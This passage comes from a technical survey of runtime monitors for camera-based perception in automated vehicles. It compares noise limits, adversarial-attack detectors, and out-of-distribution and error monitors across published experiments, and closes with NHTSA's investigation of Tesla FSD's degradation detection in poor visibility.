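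| Kind of noise | Average IoU | IoU at the worst strength | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian (random grain) | 0.43 | 0.23 | 86% | 98% |
| Poisson (like the noise of light itself) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 100% | 98% |
| Impulse (scattered bright or dark pixels) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 96% | 100% |
| Speckle (grainy texture) | 0.58 | 0.41 | 88% | 100% |

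Impulse noise cut the segmentation score by more than a third on average but caused only two failures in 100 drives. A noise limit based on the driving task would therefore accept many images that the segmentation network handles badly. The two tasks used different networks and different images, so it is unclear from this study how much of the difference comes from the task itself.

The success rates also include some poor driving. Under Gaussian noise in the Udacity simulator, the steering was far less steady even on successful drives. The measure of how quickly the car's position in the lane changed rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

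Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained both networks on altered images. The segmentation score rose from 0.39 to 0.65 in scenes with simulated rain and from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog. On clear images it rose from 0.66 to 0.72 according to their results table, or to 0.78 according to their text. The share of successful drives in the darkest conditions rose from 5% to 85%.

These gains are encouraging, but some of the improvement may come from the additional scenery rather than the alterations. The retraining images came from a scene that the original segmentation network had never trained on, and DAVE-2 trained on two new roads. The results cover only weather, not noise or attacks, so they don't show whether the retrained networks would tolerate a failing sensor.

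The study suggests defining the valid input domain with a separate noise limit for each function that uses the camera. A car could then keep using a noisy camera image to follow its lane but stop relying on it to find the edge of the pavement.

### Compressing the picture and checking the answer

A noise limit doesn't catch an adversarial change that is weaker than ordinary noise. *VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), an older study from the University of Pennsylvania, used the network itself to look for such changes. The detector classifies the image, compresses it slightly as a JPEG, and classifies it again. Compression discards fine detail that the network shouldn't need. If the first answer depended on a carefully arranged pattern of tiny changes, compression may destroy that pattern and change the answer.

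The detector compares the network's probabilities before and after compression, g and g′, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure gives different results in the two directions, so the detector takes the smaller one:

J = min[D(g‖g′), D(g′‖g)]

The detector flags the image if J reaches a threshold. Suppose a sign classifier chooses between a stop sign and a speed limit. For a clean stop sign, it gives probabilities of 97% and 3% before compression and 96% and 4% after, so J is about 0.001. For an attacked sign, it gives 10% and 90% before compression and 80% and 20% after, so J is about 1.15. The detector can therefore separate the two cases without knowing the correct answer.

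Kantaros and colleagues tested this on three standard image collections with several kinds of attack. The table compares its AUROC, in per cent, with that of a density detector, which measures how close an image's internal values in the network are to those of the training images. The density detector works much like an OOD detector.

| Images | Compression check | Density detector |
|---|---|---|
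| MNIST, handwritten digits | 57–96 | 56–92 |
| CIFAR-10, tiny colour pictures | 77–94 | 81–97 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | 86–99.8 | 43–55 |

On the larger photographs, the density detector did no better than guessing. This is evidence against assuming that distance from the training data will reveal an attack, at least with that detector. The compression check did much better on these photographs, but its scores partly reflect how well it found ordinary mistakes. Kantaros and colleagues counted as positives both the attacked images and the clean images that the network misclassified, and the ImageNet classifier misclassified more than a quarter of clean images.

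Kantaros and colleagues also tested the compression check on random noise. Its AUROC for separating noisy images from clean ones was 54% on MNIST, 55% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on ImageNet, so it hardly reacted to noise. They present this as an advantage, because the detector won't raise false alarms about noise from something like dust in the lens.

Not flagging noisy images is an advantage for an attack detector, but it also means that the check can't replace a camera monitor, because it wouldn't flag a slowly failing sensor. The noise in the test was mild, reducing the classifiers' accuracy by about one percentage point, and the comparison included only images that the network still classified correctly. Dust is also a poor example of random noise, because its shadows don't move.

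The check took 0.08 seconds per ImageNet image, or about 12 images a second. A newer computer would be faster, but the network would still have to process every image twice.

### A sticker in fifteen frames

The compression check targets tiny changes spread over an image. A sticker on a sign survives compression much better because its shapes are large and clearly visible. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, therefore changed the image's brightness instead of compressing it. The stickers in their study made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit of 35. They warn that detectors designed for OOD data or digital attacks may do poorly against physical attacks.

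A car approaching a sign takes many pictures of it, so Kaur and colleagues also combine the detector's results from several pictures. The detector checks each recent picture separately and flags the sign if at least half of the results are "adversarial". Voting in this way helps only if the detector is usually right about single pictures. If it recognises an attack in 70% of pictures and the results are independent, a vote over 15 pictures succeeds 95% of the time. If it recognises only 40%, the vote succeeds 21% of the time, which is worse than checking one picture.

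The results from successive frames are unlikely to be independent. Kaur and colleagues also assume that the car can always tell which pictures show the same sign, but an attack might disrupt that tracking too.

A majority vote is unsuitable for attacks that affect only a few frames. If an attacker disturbs two frames out of twenty, the other eighteen outvote them. But two disturbed frames a second can be enough to cause a crash, at least in simulation.

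### Attacks on two simulated cars

Sahu and colleagues tested three kinds of image attack on two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator: blur of the kind sound can cause, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that make object detectors find objects that aren't there. Each system is a single network-based program that turns sensor data into a driving path or commands. The attacker could not inspect the systems or send them test images.

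The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. The penalty is 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The table shows the scores for attacks on every frame and on every eleventh frame, or just under twice a second. The digital changes in the table are at most 8 units per value, presumably grey levels.

| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
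|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | All | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Small digital changes | All | 5.4 | 50 |
| Small digital changes | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Strong interference | All | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Constant blur was disastrous for both systems. The smaller differences in score mean little. The scores of 60 and 21.6 are exactly what one and three collisions with a vehicle produce, so each score seems to come from a single drive on a single route. Interfuser scored better under some attacks than without any. On the undisturbed drive, it ran out of time because it drove slowly and stopped unnecessarily.

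Sahu and colleagues then compared four ways of detecting the attacks. One was an OOD detector based on kernel principal component analysis, which learns the main patterns of variation in normal images and measures how much of a new image those patterns fail to reproduce. Another measured sharpness. The other two, CyberDet and the researchers' own AD², were neural networks trained on labelled examples of the same three attacks. The table shows the share of each kind of image that each detector labelled correctly.

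| Detector | Normal | Blur | Small digital changes | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel OOD detector | 0.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sharpness measure | 89.8% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| CyberDet | 97.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| AD² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The kernel detector's 100% for interference is misleading, because it also labelled nearly every normal image and every image with small digital changes as "interference". It could separate blurred images from the rest, but not much else. Its published AUROC values of 1.0 for blur, 0.5 for the digital changes and 0.63 for interference match those calculated from the final labels alone, without a range of thresholds, so the 0.5 reflects the fact that the detector never used the label for digital changes. A fairer test would have checked only whether it scored attacked images higher than normal ones. Still, a plot of the image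 features supports the same general conclusion, since images with digital changes or interference overlap heavily with normal images.

AD² checks for contradictions between three cameras with overlapping views and between two successive frames. It made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a route that it hadn't trained on. But the test included only three kinds of attack, none of them a patch, so the perfect score doesn't show that AD² recognises attacks in general. A patch on a sign is a real object that looks consistent from every camera and in every frame, so a consistency check may not detect it.

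Results against attackers who don't know about a detector overstate its protection, because an informed attacker can design an image that both misleads the network and gets past the detector. Kantaros and colleagues suggest choosing the transformation, such as compression, at random for each image so that the attacker can't prepare for a particular one. In a preliminary test, the detector's AUROC fell by only 2–5% when the attacker's assumptions about the transformation were very inaccurate.

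### Protection without an alarm

A network that reads the patched sign correctly doesn't need an alarm. Adversarial training aims for this by teaching the network on the worst images that a search program can find. Karunanayake and colleagues give the usual formula:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and L measures how wrong its answer is for an image x with the correct label y. For each training image, the program looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that causes the greatest error, then adjusts the network to reduce that error. The search slows training because the program usually has to run the network several times for each image. A network trained against small changes to all pixels may also remain vulnerable to a patch, which changes one area much more. Adversarial training can also worsen performance on ordinary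 images or reduce robustness to other kinds of damage, according to Abrecht and colleagues, and a car encounters both of these far more often than attacks.

A second sensor helps if the attack doesn't reach it and the software uses it well. In the CARLA experiment, both driving systems combined cameras with lidar. The attacks left the lidar untouched, but constant blur still reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.1. The system has to detect that the camera has become unreliable and give it less weight, and a flag could be used for this. Lidar also can't read the word on a stop sign. A map that records stop signs is a better second source for those, though it won't include signs installed since its last update.

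Checks over time work best against brief disturbances, such as a single frame in which the network mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit sign. A printed patch may cause the same error throughout the approach, just as a crack can cause a false detection that persists.

### Stops that an attacker provokes

None of these alternatives covers every attack, which is an argument for also having a detector. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car could come to a safe halt when the detector raises an alarm. That would be sensible if alarms were rare and nearly always right.

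AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal test samples, but that test is too small to rule out a rate of about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. Even one an hour would be too many if the car stopped each time. If one driving hour in 100,000 contained an attack, that rate would cause 100,000 unnecessary stops for every attack. Ferreira and colleagues similarly note that a vehicle would be much less useful if its emergency braking system stopped it for every object that a simple sensor detects.

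An attacker can also cause false alarms. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish attacks that make an unfamiliar image pass as normal from attacks that make a normal image look unfamiliar. The second kind could stop a car even when its perception network has interpreted the scene correctly. If a detector reacts to strange patterns, the attacker may not need a sophisticated design, which would make the detector an easier target than the perception network. A strange pattern on a bridge could then stop every car of that model that passes under it, including on a motorway where the drivers behind aren't expecting it.

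The car's reaction should therefore depend on what it risks by trusting the image. At the patched stop sign, it can treat the sign as unreadable, slow down and stop at the junction, which delays it by a few seconds if the alarm was false. On the motorway, it can increase its distance from the car ahead, save the image for the developers, and ignore the pattern on the bridge if the lidar and radar show a clear lane.

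## Flagging unfamiliar inputs or flagging errors

An alarm at the patched stop sign is justified only if the network misread the sign, and an unfamiliarity score doesn't measure that. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches. They regard detecting unfamiliar inputs as a stand-in for catching errors, and often a poor one.

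### The scope of a network

Let f be the network and X the set of all inputs it could receive. For each input x, a function Ω, the "oracle", gives the correct answer. The network's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

D(f) = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Guérin and colleagues call every other input out-of-model-scope (OMS). The ideal monitor rejects exactly those inputs:

m(x) = 0 (accept) if f(x) = Ω(x), and 1 (reject) otherwise

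An ideal OOD detector instead rejects every input from outside the training distribution. That boundary depends only on the task and the data, whereas the scope depends on the particular network. If a supplier trains a different network on the same images, the scope and the ideal monitor both change.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs may not match the boundary between correct and incorrect outputs. An OOD detector may therefore reject correct outputs when a network generalises to unfamiliar inputs, and miss errors the network makes on familiar ones.

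Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. When they brightened the small images of CIFAR-10 in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images already look different after the first step, but the network still classifies most of them correctly. Whoever builds the test therefore has to choose where to draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar images.

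"Out-of-model-scope" describes a way of judging monitors, not a new kind of monitor. The same program can compute the same score for out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope detection, and only the list of inputs it should have rejected differs.

### A thousand frames

Suppose a car records 1,000 frames. Of these, 900 are familiar, and the network makes errors on 27 of them. The other 100 are unfamiliar, and the network makes errors on 40 of them. A perfect OOD detector flags only the 100 unfamiliar frames, so it catches 40 of the 67 errors, misses 27, and rejects 60 correct results.

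By comparison, an imperfect monitor designed to catch errors flags 40 familiar frames, 15 of them with errors, and 40 unfamiliar frames, 35 of them with errors.

| | Perfect OOD detector | Imperfect error monitor | Ideal error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames flagged | 100 | 80 | 67 |
| Unfamiliar frames flagged | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Errors caught | 40 of 67 | 50 of 67 | 67 of 67 |
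| Correct results rejected | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Errors among accepted frames | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0% |

The imperfect monitor finds only 40% of the unfamiliar frames, so it would score poorly in a test of OOD detection. But it catches more errors than the perfect detector and rejects half as many correct results.

The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends on how common unfamiliar frames are. If u is their share, and the network's error rates are e(U) on unfamiliar and e(F) on familiar frames, the detector catches

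R = u · e(U) / [u · e(U) + (1 − u) · e(F)]

If 10% of frames are unfamiliar (u = 0.1) and the error rate is 40% on unfamiliar frames (e(U) = 0.4) and 3% on familiar ones (e(F) = 0.03), then R, the share of errors that fall on unfamiliar frames, is 60%. If only one frame in a thousand is unfamiliar and the error rates stay the same, R falls to 1.3%, so nearly all the errors are on familiar frames.

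### Fifty-four tests on small pictures

Guérin and colleagues tested their argument on general image collections, not on driving data. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers) as familiar data. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets:

- three collections of pictures with classes that the network had never learned;
- three versions of the familiar pictures with changed brightness, blur or coarse pixels;
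- three versions altered by adversarial attacks.

With two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, this made 54 scenarios.

They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which set each picture came from. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new classes, every rejection was justified, since a network can't give a correct answer for a class it doesn't know. But in the median scenario the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all on familiar pictures. Under the image changes and the attacks, it missed larger shares of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

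The 7% reflects the networks and the mix of pictures as much as OOD detection. The CIFAR-10 networks classified about 93% of familiar pictures correctly, and the CIFAR-100 networks 73%. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, the formula gives R = 93% for the CIFAR-10 networks and 79% for the CIFAR-100 networks. A better network would raise both values of R, and a more realistic share of unfamiliar pictures would lower them.

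The second experiment compared six real monitors. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, and four calculate a score from the network's logits. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the internal values that the training images produce and rejects any input whose values fall outside them. Guérin and colleagues used a statistical test to compare every pair of monitors across all 54 scenarios, first on detecting unfamiliar images and then on catching the network's errors.

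The monitors ranked differently on the two tasks. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not find the largest share of unfamiliar pictures. ReAct, a technique that clips the network's highest internal values before calculating the score, helped most clearly with detecting errors. A developer who chose a monitor based on OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. But all six monitors take their values from the network they supervise, so the experiment doesn't show how a separate encoder, like those in the driving benchmark, would rank.

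Because the goal was to catch errors, Guérin and colleagues also tried fitting the monitor only to training pictures that the network classified correctly. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 learns to accept those too. Leaving out such pictures raised the average share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of rejections that were justified.

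### Thresholds for unknown threats

For most of the monitors, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold that scored best on the test pictures. Developers can't do this for a car, because they don't know in advance what it will encounter. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), a study from the same group, measured how much this matters. It used the same image collections, network designs and disturbances, and again counted the errors caught.

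Monitors worked best when researchers set the threshold using examples of the a disturbance they then tested. Performance dropped without those examples, even when researchers used examples of eight other disturbances instead. Setting the threshold on familiar images alone generally worked better than including those other disturbances. Dang and colleagues conclude that earlier test results may not represent how monitors perform against unforeseen threats.

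The measure used to choose the threshold also mattered. With F1, 116 of 864 experiments ended with a monitor that rejected every picture. The researchers therefore also tried

g = √(recall × specificity)

Here recall is the share of errors caught, and specificity is the share of correct results accepted. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of zero, so g is zero too. Thresholds chosen this way did better on balanced measures than thresholds set by the common rule of accepting 95% of correct results.

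### Predicting errors on real roads

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, tested error monitors on driving data. They ran two trained object detectors on labelled frames from KITTI and BDD100K and counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one vehicle or person. A match required at least 50% overlap between the detection and the label. They then trained a small network to predict these errors from the detector's internal values. Unlike the monitors in the Guérin experiments, this one learned from examples of errors.

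The AUROC for separating frames with and without errors ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, and the monitor missed between 3% and 21% of the error frames. The 3% miss rate came from the same combination as the AUROC of 0.72, so the monitor must have raised many false alarms there. If the published F1 score refers to error frames, about 31% of the alarms were false. A monitor that used only the detector's confidence scores reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85.

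Keser and Knoll took their training and test frames from the same datasets, so the results don't show how well the monitor would work in a new country or with a failing camera. In practice, Ω includes only what people labelled, and Keser and Knoll found frames in which the labels omitted a bicycle or distant vehicles.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared an error monitor directly with OOD detectors, but on the everyday photographs of COCO. The monitor, which also learned from labelled errors, compares the internal values of YOLOv8 with those of DINO and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. The researchers set the thresholds to reject 5% of the COCO images in which YOLOv8 had found everybody.

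| Monitor | COCO photographs | Six kinds of unusual image, average |
|---|---|---|
| Error monitor | 84.5% | 34.2% |
| OOD detector, nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| OOD detector, ViM | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| OOD detector, GRAM | 65.4% | 29.8% |

YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the COCO photographs without a monitor, so the OOD detectors achieved almost nothing there. Guérin and colleagues would predict this, since the photographs were familiar and the errors had other causes, such as people hidden behind objects. On the unusual images, which included cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, the error monitor's advantage over the OOD detectors nearly disappeared. On sketches, the nearest-neighbour detector and ViM outperformed the error monitor. The researchers kept the same thresholds for these images, so the monitors may have rejected different shares of good results.

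Familiarity was only a rough guide to errors on street scenes too, in the benchmark by Keser and colleagues.

### A black frame on an empty road

Supporters of OOD detection can reply that a car on the road can't identify its network's errors directly, because it doesn't have Ω. *TRIM* (2026), a design for monitoring lidar-based object detection, uses the correct answers to train its monitor, but on the road the monitor has only the detector's internal values. Every error monitor therefore relies on indirect signs, like OOD detectors, and developers can test those signs only on errors they have already collected. This doesn't refute Guérin and colleagues, who want Ω for testing rather than driving.

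Predictions of how other road users will move are a partial exception. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) points out that the car can measure errors in these predictions once it sees where everyone went, and its method monitors the sequence of errors for a lasting change. But if the car predicts a cyclist's position three seconds ahead, it has to wait three seconds to check the prediction, and it then relies on its perception system to locate the cyclist.

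A stronger reply is that the network may be correct by luck. Suppose mud covers the camera, every frame is black, and the network reports no pedestrians. On a road where 2% of frames contain a pedestrian, it is right 98% of the time. By the OMS definition, the frames it gets right are within its scope, and the ideal monitor accepts them. But the network would also report no pedestrians if one were in front of the car, so an engineer would want an alarm from the first black frame.

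*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead counts an input as within the model's scope only if the network's internal values contain the features that its answer has been shown to depend on. For a runway, these might correspond to its edges and markings. A black frame that the network happened to answer correctly would then be out of scope. The difficulty with this definition is identifying those features reliably.

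A safety argument also requires a way to detect when its assumptions no longer hold, and Hodge and colleagues assign this task to OOD detection. In the 1,000-frame example, the developers measured an error rate of 3% on familiar frames. They can expect that rate on the road as long as the frames resemble those in the test. But the error monitor's lower rate of 1.8% depends on which unfamiliar frames the test happened to include.

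A detector labelled "OOD" can be poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs even if it wasn't designed to catch errors instead. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise many detectors from the opposite side to Guérin and colleagues. They argue that detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty confuse uncertain inputs with unfamiliar ones, while detectors based on its internal features confuse unfamiliar inputs with those whose features are far from the training data's. For example, a worn speed-limit sign that could read 30 or 80 is uncertain but familiar. Larger networks and more training data don't remove these confusions.

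### Noise on the runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, 2026) divides monitors into three groups. Operational design domain (ODD) monitors check the operating conditions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors compare the input with the training data without using the network. Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors look for signs of error in the network's internal values or output. Many published "OOD detectors" would belong to the last group because they rely on the network's internal values, which could be odd either because the image is strange or because the network has misread an ordinary one.

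The experiment used computer-generated images of runways during a landing approach, not street scenes. A small YOLOv5 detector had to find the runway, and it was wrong on 20% of 2,212 undisturbed test images. The OOD monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejected images with extreme values. The OMS monitor was an Outside-the-Box monitor fitted only to correct detections.

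The table gives percentages of all images in each condition.

| Images | Network wrong | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: correct results rejected | OMS monitor: errors caught | OMS monitor: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Dense fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Weak noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
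| Strong noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

On undisturbed images, the OOD and OMS monitors caught almost the same number of errors, but the OMS monitor rejected fewer than half as many correct results. In dense fog, the OOD monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the network was still right on 71%. Both results support judging monitors by how well they flag the network's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs.

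Under strong noise, however, the OMS monitor caught only about one error in seventeen, while the OOD monitor rejected every image. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the network is sensitive to the same disturbances as the network. An error monitor can therefore fail together with the component it supervises when a sensor is breaking down.

In the 1,000-frame example, suppose a failing camera now causes the 100 unfamiliar frames, and the network and error monitor perform on them as the runway network and its monitor did under strong noise. The network is wrong on 82 of these frames, and the monitor catches 5 of the errors and rejects 8 correct results. If the monitor performs as before on familiar frames, it accepts 947 frames in total, of which 89 contain errors, so the error rate among accepted frames rises from 1.8% to 9.4%. With the perfect OOD detector, that rate stays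 at 3%. Real OOD detectors aren't perfect, but a check of four simple image properties came close on this kind of noise, if rejecting correct results is acceptable.

Flagging an image that the network handles correctly may be acceptable if the camera needs repair anyway. The 2025 journal version of the survey by Ferreira and colleagues repeats the criticism of OOD detection but still distinguishes types of threat, because a monitor that catches errors well under one threat may do badly under another. Developers should therefore test a monitor against every threat that their safety analysis identifies. The type of threat also limits how the car can react. If a dog crosses the road and the network has no class for dogs, the car shouldn't count on getting a better answer by trying again.

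Dario and colleagues recommend running the monitors in sequence, with the checks on operating conditions and input before the network and the OMS monitor after it. On the undisturbed runway images, the three together caught about half of the errors, more than any pair did, so each monitor catches some errors that the other two miss. But 31% of all images were rejected despite being read correctly by the network, which the researchers consider too many for a safety-critical system.

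## Tesla's degradation detection and the US defect investigation

The runway experiment recorded whether a monitor rejected a bad image, but a driver also needs the warning early enough to act on it. The timing of warnings is central to a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining whether FSD detects when camera visibility is too poor and warns the driver in time. NHTSA calls the function that should do this the degradation detection system.

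### From radar to cameras alone

Tesla's cars once combined cameras with radar, whose radio waves pass through fog and dust better than light does. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It developed degradation detection as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current phase of the investigation.

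The investigation began on October 17, 2024 with a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 cars. A standing order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. Four of Tesla's reports described crashes in which a car had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. In one of them, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) attributes the poor visibility to conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

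NHTSA at first described the alleged defect broadly, as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In November 2024, the agency likewise said in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that it planned to focus on how well FSD performs in such conditions. By March 2026, it had narrowed the allegation to a failure of degradation detection "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately" in reduced visibility.

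Under the 2024 wording, driving badly in fog could be enough for a defect. In the 2026 wording, poor camera visibility in fog is expected, and the main question is whether the car detects it and warns the driver. Under ISO 21448, the poor visibility and the failure to detect it are separate functional insufficiencies.

### Nine crashes

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, which the agency must do before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died. NHTSA's table lists two crashes with injuries but only one injured person, with no explanation for the difference. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

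In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system did not detect the impaired view or left the driver too little time to react. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

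A detector of unfamiliar images might not have helped. Glare and fog are common, so Tesla's training data very probably contains both. The detector could have classified the frames as familiar and missed the error while the perception system was losing track of the vehicle ahead. Guérin and colleagues warn that such detectors can miss this kind of error.

Nine crashes can't show how often degradation detection fails, because the sample leaves out the cases where it worked. If FSD encounters a dust cloud and warns the driver in time, there is no crash to report. The sample may also leave out some failures. Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

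### An update and a claim about glare

On June 27, 2024, Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 28, 2023. The next day, it began developing an update to degradation detection. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it at the time.

"May have affected" is a weaker claim than "would have prevented", because an earlier alert changes the outcome only if the driver reacts to it. The documents record no expected benefit for the other six crashes. NHTSA is concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

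Tesla also made a much larger claim in an April 2025 earnings call, saying that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates camera degradation from glare. The closing report on the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), repeats this as a public statement by Tesla, not as a finding. The report adds that NHTSA has no information on when Tesla deployed "the update" or in which vehicles. It is unclear whether "the update" means photon counting or the update begun in June 2024.

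Photon counting may be separate from the update begun in June 2024. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on July 2, lists photon counting and another update, the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", but doesn't identify either as the one begun in June 2024.

The documents don't explain what photon counting means. It may mean that the network receives the image sensor's values before the image processor compresses their range. Suppose each cell can count up to 10,000 photons, and records 500 from a dark lorry and 1,000 from the road behind it. The random noise in the road's count is about √1,000 ≈ 32 photons, so the difference of 500 is about 16 times the noise.

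Now low sun scatters in the windscreen and adds 8,000 photons to each cell, bringing the counts to 8,500 and 9,000. The difference is still 500, but that is now only five times the noise, which has risen to about 95. A network with the raw values could still find the lorry, even if an image processor that compresses bright areas would make it almost invisible.

If the sun adds 12,000 photons instead, both cells reach their limit of 10,000 and the lorry disappears from the image. Halving the exposure time brings the counts back into range, at 6,250 and 6,500, but the difference is then only about three times the noise. Raw data and a better exposure can therefore greatly reduce the effects of glare, but the claim that this "eliminates" glare is hard to believe without test results. The claim also covers only glare, not fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the car.

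In the July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, the test results, and the hardware and software versions in which it is active. For each crash, Tesla also has to assess whether photon counting would have improved object detection.

### Conditions the vehicle cannot clear

The letter defines reduced visibility conditions as "circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne obscurants or light sources, that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote, windscreen wipers may clear general rain, for example, headlights may clear darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera.

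| Situation | Can the vehicle clear it? | Reduced visibility under the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wipers keep up | Yes | No |
| The same rain, wipers broken | No | Yes, if FSD can't classify properly |
| Night, headlights on | Usually | No, within the range of the headlights |
| Low sun, exposure compensation is enough | Yes | No |
| Low sun, exposure compensation is not enough | No | Yes, if FSD can't classify properly |
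| Dense airborne dust | No | Yes, if FSD can't classify properly |
| Crack in the glass in front of the camera | No | Unclear, since the examples are only obscurants and light |

The camera works as built in every row. NHTSA defines reduced visibility by what the particular vehicle can do, so the same shower can count as reduced visibility for a car with worn wiper blades but not for another car. A rule based on the ODD would apply equally to every car, and might exclude heavy rain or fog below a certain visibility. NHTSA's definition is close to the valid input domain V(h), except that h would have to include the wipers and headlights as well as the sensors.

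A software update can also change the limit. If photon counting did everything Tesla claims, glare would no longer be a reduced visibility condition for the cars that have it. Cars of the same model and age could then have different limits, which is one reason NHTSA needs to know which cars received which update.

The definition works better for classifying a crash afterwards than for deciding when to warn a driver, because a car can't check directly whether it is classifying objects properly. The definition also doesn't set a time limit for clearing an obstruction. If spray from a lorry covers the windscreen and the wiper needs a second to remove it, a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in that time.

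NHTSA counts a crash if the car detected the poor visibility, a later assessment identified it, or a consumer alleged it. If only the car's own detections counted, a detector that never reacted would have no crashes counted against it. NHTSA also counts a crash if FSD was active at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, so switching off just before impact doesn't exclude the crash.

NHTSA also asks Tesla to state FSD's limits, including the conditions in which it continues driving, those in which it hands over to the driver, and those it can't recognise. In its letter, the agency cites a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether such claims are accurate.

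### From first sight to warning

For each condition that leads to a handover, NHTSA wants four time intervals:

- from the moment an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
- from the first detection until any alert to the driver;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

Tesla also has to describe any braking or steering at or before disengagement. For every crash, NHTSA requests the speed at impact and the time between the last visibility alert and the crash.

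These intervals determine whether an alert is useful. Let t₁ be the time until recognition, t₂ the time from recognition to the alert, and t₃ the time the driver needs to react. As in the condition for late frames, the car stops within distance D if

v(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v²/(2a) ≤ D

Suppose a car travels at v = 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a dust cloud that hides a stationary vehicle. The cloud comes into view when the car is D = 240 m from that vehicle. The driver takes t₃ = 2.5 s to react and then brakes at a = 6 m/s². The car travels 75 m while the driver reacts and another 75 m while braking, which leaves 90 m, or 3 s, for recognition and the alert.

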